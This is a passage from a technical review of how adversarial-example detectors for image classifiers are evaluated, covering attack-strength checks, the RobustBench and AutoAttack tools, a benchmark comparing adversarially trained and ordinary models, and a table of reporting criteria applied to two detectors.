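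Simpler checks can also reveal a weak attack, and the tester should first run the attack against the base model alone. With a budget of 8/255, PGD and AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Yun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 92.5% to zero, but the Carlini-Wagner attack in the same tests left it at 47.2%. Adding the detector at a 5% false-positive rate raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack to 96.1%, but nearly half of that figure came from attacks that had failed without the detector.

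An attack's success rate should also rise with its budget. With no limit on the change, an attacker can submit a real image from another class, which a useful detector should accept, so an attack that still fails with no limit has a fault. Yun and colleagues used a similar check to choose the size of an L2 attack. They raised the budget until the base model's accuracy reached zero, which happened at 0.6. RLT's AUC was 98.1% against this attack and 99.5% against an L∞ attack.

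Testing more than one norm matters most for detectors trained on attacks, as the verifier's poor results against L2 changes show. Testing several budgets is also useful, because a detector may catch large changes but miss small ones. In Yun and colleagues' tests, the score based on rebuilding earlier layers generally improved as the budget grew, while the output-based score often got worse.

A tester can check for misleading gradients by also running an attack that doesn't use gradients. This attack must try to lower the detector's score as well as fool the base model. If it finds more successful inputs than the gradient-based attack, the gradient-based result overstates the system's robustness. SimBA is not suitable for this check because it ignored the detector's score, even though it reduced the unprotected model's accuracy to 5.5% with 1,000 queries.

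### RobustBench, AutoAttack and VanillaBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for models that resist adversarial examples. It lists each model's accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, along with details such as the architecture and any extra training data. Using the same attack and budget for every model in a category makes the scores much easier to compare than results from separate papers.

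Combining several attacks, as AutoAttack does, helps because one may succeed where another fails. On one defence that Zimmermann and colleagues tested, accuracy was 32.3% under the original PGD attack, 8.2% under AutoAttack's version of PGD, and 0.7% under FAB.

RobustBench's two scores don't account for rejected inputs, because both measure only how often the model's first choice is the correct class. To rank detectors, a leaderboard would also need to record the false-positive rate and set a rule for counting rejections. AutoAttack tries only to change the predicted class. Vashagh and Razavi-Far adapted it by using its outputs as starting points for 80 further PGD steps aimed at both the base model and the verifier.

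*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, measures the loss of ordinary accuracy that accompanies robustness by comparing 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with normally trained models on clean inputs. One comparison uses models with the same or a closely related architecture, which comes closest to isolating the effect of the training. The table gives averages for each category, and the last column includes only models with an exact match.

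| Category | Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Loss against a related architecture | Loss against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

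Only 90 of the 186 models have exact matches. Ten of these are on CIFAR-100, where limiting the comparison to them changes the average loss by 3.5 points. Losses also vary widely within a category. Among the exact matches on CIFAR-10 with L∞ attacks, they range from 2.2 to 15.8 points. The leaderboard data in *VanillaBench* covers models published up to 2024, so newer models may do better.

If a rejected clean image counts as an error, detection with RLT at a 5% false-positive rate lowered clean accuracy by about 4.0 points, roughly half the average loss from adversarial training. But with an ordinary base model, RLT stopped only 21% to 23% of the attacks designed to evade it, while the average CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard kept 53.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. The attacks differ, so this comparison is approximate, but RLT gave much less protection.

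The leaderboard also allows a rough comparison between adversarially trained models and SelfChecker++. On an equal mix of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, the average L∞ model would classify about 70% correctly. The most robust model, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% under AutoAttack, would reach about 84%. SelfChecker++ averaged 57.1% on a similar mix. However, many leaderboard models are far larger than ResNet-20, and the budget of the attacks on SelfChecker++ is unknown. A firm comparison would require training ResNet-20 adversarially and running the same attacks on both systems.

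There appears to be no widely used benchmark of this kind for detectors, and recent studies use such different tests that their results can't be ranked. Yun and colleagues used a ResNet-110 for their main CIFAR-10 comparison, with perturbations of up to 0.05 for FGSM and 0.02 for PGD, to match earlier papers. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked a ResNet-18 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and kept only attacks that made the network predict a chosen wrong class. They designed another set of tests for *GraphRectify*, with three datasets, three changes of network, five amounts of training data and four attacks. NeuroTrace's tests allowed perturbations of up to 0.3.

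A shared benchmark would be harder to build for detectors than for classifiers. A fixed attack cannot target a detector it wasn't written for, so each entry would need a new attack and a way to check that attack's strength. Zimmermann and colleagues' tests could check the attacks, but someone would still have to write them.

### A reporting table

Until such a benchmark exists, readers have to judge each paper's tests themselves. The table lists what to look for and applies those criteria to SelfChecker++ and to Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier.

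| What to look for | SelfChecker++ (2022) | Verifier (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of attacks and ordinary mistakes, listed separately | Combined, without separate numbers | 1,000 successful attacks per test, all on images first classified correctly |
| Norm and perturbation budget | Not given | L∞ at 8/255 and L2 at 3.0 |
| Attack share, if the paper reports overall accuracy | Not given; the scores imply about half | Not applicable, since it reports detection only |
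| Detection at 1% and 5% false positives | One setting, with 0.7% to 7.7% false positives | Both |
| Threshold set on separate clean data | Validation images, with no target rate | 15% of the training images, kept for this purpose |
| False-positive rate on changed clean data | Not tested | Not tested |
| The seven baselines | Three | Highest probability and feature-based detectors, but no adversarially trained model used alone |
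| Counts or intervals, and repeated training | Averages of three runs, without intervals | Three training runs, with standard deviations |
| Attacks aimed at the detector | None | Three L∞ methods and one L2 method |
| Same treatment for competing detectors | Same detector-unaware attacks | A separate attack aimed at each detector |
| Evidence that the attack is strong | Base model's accuracy on the mixed inputs | At least 96% of attacks reached the chosen class; no planted examples |
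| Accuracy of the alarm and of the advice, listed separately | Alarm rates and overall accuracy, but not how often the advice was right | No advice |
| Time per input | 68 to 259 milliseconds after an alarm | 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds |
| Public code | Yes | Yes |
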